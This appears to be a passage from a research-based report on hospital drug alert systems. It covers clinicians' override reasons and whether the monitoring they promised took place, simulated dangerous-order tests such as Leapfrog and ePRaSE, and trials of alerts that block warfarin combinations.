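Wright and colleagues collected drug interaction alerts from ten US health systems for 2016. Clinicians overrode 2.8 million alerts that year and chose a reason from a menu for 2.0 million of them. The menus had between three and 100 options, and the researchers sorted all 177 options into 12 categories.

| Category | Share of recorded reasons | Sites offering it |
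|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 20.5% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18.2% | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | 5.9% | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | 5.1% | 3 |
| Not related to drug interactions | 4.2% | 7 |

One site required a reason for every override and supplied two thirds of the total, so these shares largely reflect the reasons on its menu. The ranking can differ at other sites. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which covers 6,551 overrides at one hospital, doctors chose "will monitor" for 33.0%, a dose adjustment for 27.1% and prior tolerance for 25.7%.

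Half of the 177 override reasons clinicians could choose made no sense for a drug interaction, mostly because hospitals used one menu for every type of alert. Clinicians still chose these reasons almost 85,000 times, sometimes answering an interaction warning with a statement such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Careless answers are probably more common than this count suggests, because a random click on "benefit outweighs risk" looks the same in the record as a considered judgment.

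Requiring clinicians to give a reason doesn't ensure that they give a useful one. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters. Alsaidan and colleagues found that doctors in Riyadh gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. About two thirds of the 13,461 typed entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "CCCC".

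### Whether the promised monitoring took place

When a clinician gives "will monitor" as the reason for an override, a reviewer can check the chart to see whether the clinician did. Slight and colleagues did this for the interaction alerts in Boston primary care practices. A pharmacist looked for evidence of each stated reason, with a deadline for each test. For example, the clinician had three weeks to order a clotting test for a patient on warfarin and three days to order a methotrexate level.

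| Reason given | Evidence required | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | Test ordered by the deadline | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | Dose changed, or patient monitored if the alert gave no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug (five half-lives) | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | Any likely reason in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

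A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug. The last two reasons held up better partly because neither required the clinician to do anything more.

Some patients may have had their tests outside the hospital network, so 36% could be too low. But the pharmacist didn't check the charts for another 97 overrides where clinicians had promised monitoring. The researchers had already judged these overrides inappropriate because the drug pairs were too dangerous, so these were the combinations that most needed monitoring.

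The reason a clinician chose also seems to have influenced whether the override was judged appropriate. Overrides marked "already tolerated" or "other" went straight to chart review, and the published counts imply that none was among the 158 judged inappropriate. So a clinician who chose "other" and typed nothing passed the first screen regardless of the drug pair. This makes the study's overall finding that 68.2% of overrides were appropriate harder to trust.

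Follow-through also varied by job. Staff physicians did what they said they would in 67 of 143 cases (47%), and nurses did in 49 of 59 (83%). The researchers did not adjust for the reasons each group gave, so nurses may have made fewer promises that required a test.

Clinicians often promise to act later when they override other kinds of alert too. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the study of a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 alerts, and for 89% of them chose a reason that put off the next step, such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. The researchers took this as a sign that doctors had read the advice and had good reason to wait, but did not report whether the doctors later did what they said they would. Doctors could also choose "remind me next visit" without giving a reason.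 They did so 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they put the alert off again at the next visit.

### 93,010 overrides at Johns Hopkins

Between October and December 2024, 73 pharmacists at nine Johns Hopkins outpatient pharmacies overrode 93,010 alerts. Johns Hopkins pharmacists published the figures in 2026. The software offered four buttons and an optional comment.

| Button, from left to right | Share of overrides |
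|---|---|
| Clinician Reviewed | 89.4% |
| Dose Appropriate | 10.0% |
| Benefit Outweighs Risk | 0.5% |
| Inaccurate Warning | 0.1% |

Pharmacists most often chose the first button, "Dose Appropriate". They chose it 9,323 times, although only 1,779 of the alerts were about dose, so at least four fifths of those answers were given to other kinds of alert, such as those for duplicate drugs or food interactions. A correct dose can be relevant to an interaction between two drugs, but it is rarely relevant to a warning about food.

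Pharmacists added a comment to only 78 of the 6,923 drug interaction overrides, or 1.1% (the published figure is 1.2%). All of these alerts warned of severe or contraindicated combinations. Some pharmacists wrote that the patient had taken the combination before or had filled one of the prescriptions years ago, and others wrote that the patient would stop taking a drug before surgery.

The override reason "Clinician Reviewed" doesn't show what the clinician checked, if anything. Suppose two pharmacists each see a warning about two drugs that lengthen the QT interval. One finds a recent normal electrocardiogram and calls the prescriber, while the other clicks the leftmost button without reading the warning. The software records the same reason for both, so a model trained on such records to predict overrides couldn't distinguish the two cases.

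Pharmacists' heavy use of the "Clinician Reviewed" button at Johns Hopkins is a reason to suspect routine clicking, but it doesn't prove that they ignored the alerts. A hospital could test for habit by changing the order of the buttons. If "Clinician Reviewed" lost most of its share when it moved to the far right, pharmacists had been choosing it largely for its position. The hospital could also check whether pharmacists had opened the patient's chart before answering. The Johns Hopkins data include neither test, nor any review of whether the overrides were justified.

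### Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning"

Clinicians may choose a rarely used reason more deliberately than a common one. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* covers 26,501 overrides in Boston intensive care units, where clinicians could pick one of six reasons or give none. They marked 268 overrides (1.0%) as "Inaccurate warning". Only 22 of 493 clinicians used the label, and even the resident who used it most did so for 39% of their overrides, which suggests that they did not select it by habit.

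Of the 93 overrides that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions, reviewers judged 61 (66%) appropriate. This rate is lower than in the follow-up study of six intensive care units at the same hospital, where reviewers judged 81.6% of overrides appropriate across all the reasons clinicians gave. The two samples contained different mixes of alerts, so the comparison is rough, but the label doesn't prove that an alert was wrong.

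The label was more useful for finding specific faults. Some dose alerts didn't account for dialysis, or treated a drug as dosed by weight when it wasn't. In one case, the software matched a patient's recorded heparin allergy to the saline in an order for potassium chloride. A hospital can correct such a rule once and prevent the same false alert for later patients.

### Angry comments as fault reports

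Clinicians sometimes use the comment box to complain. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues tested whether these complaints could reveal broken alerts at Partners HealthCare, which includes the Brigham. They studied rule-based reminders about care, such as those for a missing test or drug, from May 2015 to March 2017. Of the 282 rules that fired, 120 had at least ten comments.

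A researcher read up to 50 comments for each rule and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. She called a rule broken if it had fired at least once when its stated logic should have prevented it. If it had followed its logic but missed something important in the chart, she classed it as one that could be improved. A second researcher checked each classification.

The researchers found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. One rule was supposed to warn about low or missing potassium results in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. A clinician had typed "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", a normal potassium level. The rule misfired when the laboratory had entered text instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" (blood cells in the sample had burst). Fixing the rule cut its alerts from 977 to 474 a week.

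The 75 faulty rules are 27% of all rules that fired. Aaron and colleagues call this a lower bound because they did not examine rules with few comments. But a single misfire was enough to classify a rule as faulty, so the count doesn't show how often these rules misfired.

Reading every comment takes time, so the researchers also tried three ways of ranking the rules. They measured each with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random ranking.

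| Ranking method | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 0.723 | 16 |
| Classifier trained on hand-labeled comments | 0.738 | 17 |

Picking 20 rules at random would have turned up about 12 faulty ones, so the word list found only about four more. The list may do less well elsewhere, because the researchers tested it on the same comments they built it from. The trained classifier took much more work for little gain, and the hospital network dropped it. The network's alert team now receives a daily email of all the previous day's comments, with the irritated ones highlighted.

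Override comments can reveal a rule that has been wrong since it was introduced, which a hospital would miss if it looked only for sudden changes in the number of alerts. Comments don't help find rules that fail to fire, because clinicians have no alert to comment on.

### What junior doctors say about alerts

Interviews can cover what doctors were thinking, which they seldom record when they override an alert. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals, lasting 33 minutes on average. None of the doctors described being fatigued by every alert, or by no alerts at all. The researchers concluded that alert fatigue falls on a continuum, depending on the alert, the doctor and the circumstances.

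Sometimes doctors don't notice an alert at all. Sometimes they recognize it from its title or color and dismiss it without reading the details, which one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole". Other alerts are so hard to understand that doctors become frustrated and, in some cases, start dismissing them to save effort.

These accounts make response times harder to interpret. Doctors often didn't feel fatigued by alerts they recognized and dismissed quickly, and some found them useful as prompts. A slow response may mean that the doctor is considering the advice carefully or that she can't understand it. An override log wouldn't show that a confused doctor needs a clearer message.

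The doctors also described social reasons for overriding. Some had learned to click through alerts by watching colleagues do it. Others gave alerts little attention when a senior doctor had told them to order the drug, or when the alert went to the whole team and responsibility for it seemed shared. Dividing work between professions can also cause needless alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to check a patient's home medications that fires if the physician starts before the pharmacist has finished. A physician who overrides that prompt is not necessarily being inattentive.

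Views on requiring a reason for overrides were fairly positive for important alerts, since having to answer made doctors at least skim the message. But one doctor recalled often choosing "advice ignored" as a junior without really understanding why. That log entry would be accurate but wouldn't show that the doctor didn't understand the warning.

Self-report is least useful for alerts a doctor never noticed, because she can't describe them. She may also overestimate how well she recognizes the others. The researchers had no log data or observations to check the doctors' accounts against, and people who volunteer for an interview about alerts may have stronger feelings about them than their colleagues. Some participants linked fatigue to missed doses and to prescriptions for drugs the patient was allergic to. These accounts show what doctors fear and remember, but not how often fatigue causes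 such errors.

### Satisfaction with alerts

*Implementation of medication alert systems and pharmacist satisfaction* (Omoto, Inagaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 65 hospitals in Iwate, Japan, on what pharmacists thought of their alert software, with separate questions about alerts for pharmacists and alerts for physicians. According to Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026), median satisfaction was 5 for checks on drugs that patients must not take together, 2.5 for allergy checks and 2 for checks against the patient's diseases. The article doesn't give the scale, so the scores are only useful for comparison with each other.

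Pharmacists complained about too many alerts and about results that conflicted with their own judgment. They also said that patient records and pharmacy software weren't connected, so they had to re-enter data by hand. This might explain the pattern in the scores, because a check for two incompatible drugs needs only the medication list, while the other two checks need reliable information about the patient's allergies and diagnoses.

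A hospital can't judge from user satisfaction whether clinicians follow the alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers overrode most "very severe" interaction alerts, yet surveyed users were highly satisfied with the system. Doctors may value the occasional useful warning enough to put up with the rest. They may also like knowing that the software is checking, even if they rarely change an order.

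Prescribers in the same survey said they often overrode alerts because they had already arranged monitoring, such as a follow-up electrocardiogram, which helps explain the overrides in the log. A hospital can check for that order before it shows the alert, but a doctor who enters "will monitor" may forget to arrange the monitoring.

### Reasons that could start the next step

At the ten US sites, choosing "will monitor" as an override reason did not order a test. Only one site had built alerts that let clinicians order precautions directly, and only for a few interactions. Wright and colleagues recommend making such alerts standard. A warfarin warning, for example, would show the latest clotting result and let the clinician order the next test in the same window. Other override reasons could also be linked to actions.

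| Reason | What the software could do |
|---|---|
| Will monitor | Offer the test, and hide the alert if monitoring is already in place |
| Will adjust dose | Let the clinician change the dose from the alert |
| Will stop the other drug | Let her stop it from the alert |
| Defer to pharmacist or another doctor | Send the order to that person for approval |
| Patient does not have this allergy | Offer to remove the allergy from the record |
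| Inaccurate warning | Report the alert to the team that maintains the rules |

Deferring to someone else is especially risky when the software doesn't send the override reason to that person. A doctor who chooses "defer to pharmacist" may believe a pharmacist will look into the drug interaction, but the software doesn't necessarily notify the pharmacist. Showing the reason to colleagues may also change how carefully a doctor answers.

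A clinician who overrides an alert with the reason "benefit outweighs risk" doesn't need to order anything further, so adding an order would only create work. When the reason is "will monitor", the software could offer a test and then notify the clinician if nobody had ordered it by a deadline like those in the Boston chart review.

The kidney disease alert shows the limits of putting orders inside an alert. It came with a blood test already selected, but doctors moved the test into their basket for only 28% of alerts and signed the order for roughly 9% of all alerts. The alert appeared when doctors opened the chart, often before they had spoken to the patient. One wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Doctors may have acted later, since 49.9% of patients in the alert group received care in line with the advice, compared with 34.6% in the group without alerts.

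Doctors can also sign preselected orders by mistake, as they appear to have done in four cases with a drug order from the kidney disease alert. One patient noticed the error when the visit summary listed losartan, a blood pressure drug the patient had never taken. An unnecessary blood test is usually less harmful than an unintended drug, so hospitals can preselect tests more freely than prescriptions.

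## Tests with simulated dangerous orders

Hospitals can enter dangerous orders for fictitious patients and see how their own software responds. These tests can find dangerous orders that the software lets through without a warning, which logs, chart reviews and clinicians' comments can't reveal because they all start with an alert that appeared.

The best-known test of this kind is part of a voluntary annual survey of hospitals run by the Leapfrog Group, a coalition of US health care purchasers. Researchers at the University of Utah and Brigham and Women's Hospital designed the test and took almost all of its dangerous orders from real cases in which patients were injured or died.

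### How the Leapfrog test works

Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) sets out the procedure for adult hospitals:

1. Staff download 9 to 13 fictitious patients, each with an age, weight, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results. They enter them into the hospital's live system or an exact copy of it.
2. A clinician who regularly prescribes at the hospital enters and signs each test order. Pharmacists, nurses and informatics staff may not do this step.
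3. She writes down any warning she received, then cancels the order before entering the next one.
4. Staff copy her notes into an online form, and someone chosen by the chief executive confirms that the answers are accurate.
5. The website scores the answers immediately.

The hospital has three hours to enter the patients and another three for the rest of the test, but most hospitals finish everything in under three hours. The orders fall into eight categories.

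| Category | Example | Does the check need patient data? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug combinations | Clonazepam with lorazepam, two sedatives | No |
| Excessive dose | Ten times the normal dose of digoxin | No |
| Route | Hydroxyzine into a vein | No |
| Diagnosis | A non-selective beta-blocker for a patient with asthma | Yes |
| Age | Diazepam for a patient over 65 | Yes |
| Laboratory results | Nitrofurantoin for a patient with severe kidney failure | Yes |
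| Monitoring | Warfarin without a prompt for a clotting test | No |
| Excessive alerts | Captopril with hydrochlorothiazide, a routine pair for high blood pressure | No |

Interruptive and passive alerts both count, so a colored flag beside the order earns the same credit as a hard stop. Information the clinician must click to see does not count. A hospital can also pass some items without an alert. For example, if the order screen won't accept 1,000 mg of phenytoin a day, the hospital gets credit for preventing the overdose.

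The last category checks for over-alerting, using low-priority combinations that a good system should not warn about. The test also contains control orders that should not trigger a warning in any system. If a hospital reports too many warnings on the control orders, Leapfrog rejects its result and the hospital must wait 120 days to try again. This rule mainly prevents cheating, since a hospital could otherwise claim a warning for every order.

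### Scores from 2009 to 2018

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analyzed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals. The number taking the test rose from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018. The scores below are the average percentage of dangerous orders that the software handled correctly.

| Part of the test | 2009 | 2018 |
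|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergy | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Age | 17.7% (2011) | 33.2% |

Basic checks cover allergies, routes, single doses, duplicates and drug interactions. Advanced checks cover daily doses, age, diagnosis, laboratory results and monitoring. Hospitals did as well on daily-dose checks as on the basic ones, but worse on the other advanced checks, including those for laboratory results (such as kidney function) and prompts for monitoring.

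Hospitals therefore did best on allergy alerts and worse on kidney alerts. In Karen Nanji's two Boston studies, clinicians were usually right to override allergy alerts but rarely right to override kidney alerts. A missing kidney warning may matter more than a missing allergy warning, at least where the kidney rules are as accurate as they were in those studies.

Much of the improvement seems to have come in a single year. In *The tradeoffs between safety and alert fatigue*, Co, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) followed 1,599 hospitals that took the test in both 2017 and 2018. Their average score rose eight points, from 58.1% to 66.2%, while the average in Classen and colleagues' larger sample rose less than 12 points over the whole period. The developers had updated the test orders in 2017, so scores may have dropped that year because the orders were unfamiliar, then recovered in 2018. Genuine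 improvement could also explain part of the gain.

Alerting improved less for the most dangerous orders. Hospitals' systems gave an appropriate alert for 78.8% of potentially fatal orders in 2017 and 83.0% in 2018, when they still missed about one in six. Co and colleagues concluded that hospitals were not fixing the most dangerous gaps in alerting first.

These averages may overstate how well US hospitals as a whole would score, because hospitals that volunteer for a safety test probably care more about safety than the rest. Classen and colleagues also kept only the higher score when a hospital took the test twice in a year.

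According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the 2026 standard only if it enters at least 85% of inpatient medication orders electronically and warns prescribers about at least 60% of the common, serious errors in the test. A hospital can therefore pass while missing four in ten of these errors. The factsheet gives no national average, so it doesn't show whether scores have risen since 2018.

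### Hospitals with the same software

Hospitals that buy the same record system can get very different scores. Classen and colleagues found that average scores ranged from 53.4% to 67.4% across vendors, but vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. Vendor and hospital characteristics, such as size, location and teaching status, together explained 14.6%. Each of the nine leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score.

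Local settings probably account for much of the remaining variation. A hospital decides which rules to switch on, which severity levels to show and whether warnings go to the doctor or only to the pharmacist. Chance may also explain some of the remaining variation, since a hospital's score depends on a limited set of orders.

A test of one drug knowledge base gives more direct evidence about the effect of settings. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, published in January 2026, reports that the product scored 94% with all of its functions switched on. US hospitals averaged 58 to 66% in 2017 and 2018. Those hospitals used many different products, but the gap suggests that hospitals could detect many more of these errors with software they already own. Switching everything on would also bring back warnings that hospitals had turned off because they were rarely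 useful.

Leapfrog requires each hospital to take its own test, even if a chain uses one system throughout. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, said in Relias Media's *Study shows 'troubling results' with CPOE alerts* that hospitals with the same system "invariably" perform differently because of local customization.

### ePRaSE and tests for children

England has a similar test, the Electronic Prescribing Risk and Safety Evaluation (ePRaSE), which dates from 2019. Hospital staff enter prescriptions for fictitious patients on their own system and record whether the system reduces the risk of an error.

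Klein, Tsanas and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation study to quantitatively assess the performance of electronic prescribing systems*, recruited 68 pharmacists from 45 NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. The trusts used 13 different systems. Performance varied considerably between systems and between trusts using the same system, which supports the American finding about local settings. The pharmacists were volunteers, so their trusts may not be representative of others.

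More hospitals have taken part since then. The ePRaSE team reports in *ePRaSE recognised in latest HSSIB investigation as key tool* (2026) that 107 organizations completed the latest round. It also describes "emerging evidence of improvement" among trusts that repeated the assessment, but does not quantify the improvement.

In *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge*, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) recommended that the NHS consider making the ePRaSE test mandatory every year. The NHS replied that its pilot had accessibility problems and that it would run a longer one before deciding. In May 2026, HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* found that England still lacked core national safety standards for the design or purchase of these systems. This time HSSIB encouraged manufacturers and NHS organizations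 to take part in ePRaSE and recommended a national set of minimum safety requirements.

Children need separate tests because many of their doses depend on weight. In a pediatric version of the Leapfrog test, order entry systems identified an average of 62% of potential errors, with individual institutions ranging from 23% to 91%. Hospitals that had used their systems for longer did not score better on their first test, but scores rose by about four percentage points a year afterward. Practicing with the test, or fixing problems it revealed, may therefore improve scores more than years of ordinary use.

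In a study reported by The Pharmaceutical Journal in June 2019, pharmacists at 22 NHS hospital sites simulated 49 prescribing errors that experts had agreed were likely to harm a child. The sites' pediatric systems did not prevent most of the errors.

### Whether higher scores mean fewer injuries

The main evidence linking Leapfrog scores to patient harm is a 2013 study by Leung and colleagues. In it, hospitals had four fewer preventable adverse drug events per 100 admissions for every five-point increase in score, a 43% relative reduction.

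The association is too strong to read as the effect of the alerts alone. If four fewer events is a 43% reduction, the starting rate was about 9.3 per 100 admissions. The national average rose by 11.7 points between 2009 and 2018, which would imply 9.4 fewer events per 100 admissions and therefore no preventable events at all. If each five-point rise instead cuts the remaining events by 43%, the total reduction is:

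1 − 0.57^(11.7 ÷ 5) = 73%

Even that fall would be extraordinarily large for a modest improvement in software. Hospitals with high scores may also have more pharmacists, closer monitoring or a stronger safety culture, any of which could prevent injuries. The trials that Holbrook and colleagues reviewed are better evidence of what alerts do alone, and they showed no significant reduction in harmful drug interactions.

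### A warning is not a corrected order

In the Leapfrog test, a clinician records whether a warning appeared, not whether a busy doctor would have changed the order. UCSF would have earned full credit for the order that led to the Septra overdose, because its software warned about it.

The fictitious patients also have tidier records than real ones. Staff enter each diagnosis where the software can find it, and every patient has a creatinine result. A real patient's asthma may appear only in a doctor's notes, and then a rule that passed the test would not warn about a beta-blocker. The score therefore reflects how the software performs with complete data more than how it performs in daily use.

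Hospitals can also prepare for the test, and a public grade gives them a reason to do so. Leapfrog Group's *Measures, Reporting Periods, and Data Sources* (2026) lists order entry among the measures behind the group's Hospital Safety Grade. Staff can take a practice test as often as they like, although it always has the same eight orders. Leapfrog tells hospitals which potentially fatal orders they missed and which low-priority combinations triggered alerts, but it withholds their other mistakes to protect the real test.

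Preparing for the test can improve safety. InformationWeek's *CPOE Systems Fail Leapfrog Test* describes hospitals that reconsidered their alert settings with doctors and pharmacists before retaking an early version. Real patients benefited if the hospitals corrected a whole class of missing warnings, but if they added rules only for drugs they remembered from the test, their scores would have risen much more than safety did. Outsiders can't easily tell which they did, because each hospital's own staff enter the orders and report the results.

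### Equal scores with different numbers of alerts

A hospital can also raise its score by warning about more orders of every kind. KevinMD's *Computerized physician order entry CPOE affects patient safety* (2010) asked whether high-scoring hospitals prevented more errors or just had more doctors "mindlessly dismissing more alerts".

Co and colleagues later found some support for this concern. Hospitals that alerted on at least one low-priority "nuisance" order scored three percentage points higher overall. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation of hospitals' scores, which was about 15 points in 2018, so over-alerting explains little of the variation in scores. Performance on nuisance orders barely changed, from 89.0% in 2017 to 89.7% in 2018, which seems to mean that hospitals correctly showed no alert for about nine in ten of these orders.

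Suppose two hospitals each score 66%. As in the earlier worked example, 50 of every 10,000 real orders are dangerous, and both hospitals flag 33 of them. Hospital A also flags 2% of safe orders, while Hospital B flags 20%. If frequent false alarms make clinicians less attentive, those at Hospital A might act on two thirds of the true alerts and those at Hospital B on one third.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
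|---|---|---|
| Test score | 66% | 66% |
| Dangerous orders flagged | 33 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Safe orders flagged | 199 | 1,990 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| Dangerous orders corrected | 22 | 11 |

Hospital B has the same score as Hospital A but shows nearly nine times as many alerts and corrects half as many dangerous orders. Even with a perfect score, it would correct only about 17 if its clinicians' response rate stayed the same, still fewer than Hospital A. The response rates are invented, but the example shows that a higher score doesn't guarantee safer prescribing.

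Hospital B might pass the items that test for over-alerting. If the test had five such items and the hospital had a 20% chance of alerting on each, it would have about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five. These items also cover only drug combinations, so they wouldn't detect excessive dose warnings like those in Riyadh. A hospital could address this by using its own log to report alerts per 100 real orders next to its test score.

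## Trials of alerts that block an order

If clinicians dismiss a warning about a dangerous order, a hospital can block the order instead. Whether blocking is better depends on how well an ordinary alert works and on what happens to patients who needed the blocked drug.

### What alerts achieve without blocking

A 2025 systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, collected 69 studies of alerts that appeared while clinicians were prescribing. Prescribing improved in 58 of them (84%). The share was lower in randomized trials (8 of 13) than in before-and-after and time-series studies (50 of 56). Only 12 of those 56 studies accounted for seasonal changes in prescribing, so some of the improvements may have had causes other than the alerts.

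Results also varied by type of alert. Prescribing improved in 8 of 9 studies of formulary alerts and 9 of 11 studies of alerts based on laboratory results, but in only 5 of 10 studies of drug interaction alerts. One of the five successful drug interaction studies tested an alert that blocked the order rather than an ordinary warning, and without that study, prescribing improved in 4 of 9.

These counts don't show how much prescribing improved, and the reviewers did not pool the results because the studies were too different. Holbrook and colleagues' meta-analysis estimates that interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing. If doctors would have changed 10% of the orders without the alert, they would change about 19% with it. The literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* cites a 22% decrease in prescription errors with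 drug alerts.

Other reviews are less favorable. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a 2025 review, reports favorable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts against unnecessary tests and treatments. It also cites a 2017 review in which 53% of studies found better prescribing.

Evidence on patient outcomes is more limited. The 2025 review cites a 2020 meta-analysis of controlled trials by Kwan and colleagues as evidence that decision support improves care, but it also cites a later review that found the effect of prescribing alerts on patient outcomes unclear. Of the 11 studies in the 2025 review that reported patient outcomes, seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. In another of the 11, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery, although the researchers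 considered the rate acceptable.

### Blocking warfarin with an antibiotic

The difference between too little warfarin and too much is small. Patients who also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose, are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

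Withholding either drug is also risky. A patient who misses warfarin may develop a clot. The antibiotic is the drug of choice for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weak immune systems. Substitutes may protect these patients less well against other infections. *Nocardiosis in Immunocompromised Patients on Alternative Pneumocystis Prophylaxis* (2021) describes 25 patients on a substitute who developed nocardiosis, a bacterial infection that the antibiotic also prevents.

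Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a block on this combination at two Philadelphia hospitals. They randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the block or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk.

Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that the alert described combining warfarin with the antibiotic as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians ordering warfarin were to stop the antibiotic first, and those with an urgent need for the antibiotic were to call the pharmacy. They could also get the order through without calling by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, but clinicians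 used this exception only seven times.

The researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because of that exception. They counted a response as desired if, within 10 minutes, the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert. In the control group, the software identified orders that would have triggered the alert but did not show it.

| | Block | Pharmacist phone call |
|---|---|---|
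| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered the rule | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analyzed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). This means the block raised the odds of the desired response about eightfold, compared with a doubling in Holbrook and colleagues' meta-analysis, though the two figures come from different comparisons. The effect weakened over time. Desired responses were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

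The 10-minute measure probably favors the block. A pharmacist may take longer than 10 minutes to see an order and phone the prescriber, and a change after that call would not count. Every abandoned order also counts as a success, even if the patient needed the drug.

The trial may also have counted some successes as failures. Of the 83 undesired responses in the block group, 78 involved warfarin, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. These would have included any case where a doctor stopped the antibiotic as instructed and then entered warfarin again within 10 minutes. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

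### The four treatment delays

The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it considered the block so obviously better that the control group would be at a disadvantage. It approved the trial on the condition that the researchers check for unintended consequences every month. They found four, all in the block group:

- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
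- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One patient's warfarin was delayed by one day.
- Another patient's warfarin was delayed by three days.

The records showed no infection or clot that these delays could have caused. The board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early, in February 2007, after six months.

The four delays occurred in a group of nearly a thousand clinicians, but the block affected only 52 patients. If all four delayed patients were among those 52, about one in 13 had a delay (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 19%). The comparison with usual practice is less clear because the researchers looked for delays caused by the block, and a pharmacist's phone call can also lead a doctor to postpone a drug.

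The trial didn't show whether the block prevented any bleeding. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they could not tell whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs. The board therefore had evidence that the block caused delays, but its only evidence of benefit was a change in ordering.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It didn't clearly explain how a doctor ordering warfarin could proceed if the patient needed both drugs. It also didn't mention the *Pneumocystis* exception, which might have helped the critically ill patient if the doctors were trying to prevent that infection.

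The hospitals went back to pharmacist phone calls. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reason, such as HIV.

### An alert that required an answer

In another trial at the two hospitals, the same group tested an alert that required a response but did not block the order. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied the use of warfarin with nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen.

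NSAIDs make bleeding more likely because they damage the lining of the stomach and gut, interfere with the blood cells that form clots, and increase sensitivity to warfarin. Combining them with warfarin is common. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* cites a large US study in which 24% of patients on warfarin received an NSAID within two years.

The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007 and included 1,963 clinicians. Half saw the commercial system's passive alert. The others saw a customized alert. They had to enter a reason to override it, according to Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

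Clinicians gave the desired response to 114 of 464 customized alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.16. This interval is compatible with anything from a 31% reduction in the odds to more than a doubling, but there was no sign of an effect like that of the block.

The two trials overlapped for six months and recruited from the same staff, so many clinicians were probably in both. Differences between the clinicians are therefore unlikely to explain the results. But the drugs and the control groups differed. A doctor may consider a few days of the painkiller less dangerous than the antibiotic, or may find the painkiller harder to replace.

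*Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs* reports that ordinary alerts in 15 primary care clinics also reduced prescriptions for drugs that interact with warfarin, including NSAIDs. Primary care doctors may have more time to find an alternative, and the study compared the alerts with no alert rather than a passive one. The next section covers later trials that tested whether asking doctors for a reason that colleagues could see worked better than asking for a private one.

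### Where hard stops worked and where staff avoided them

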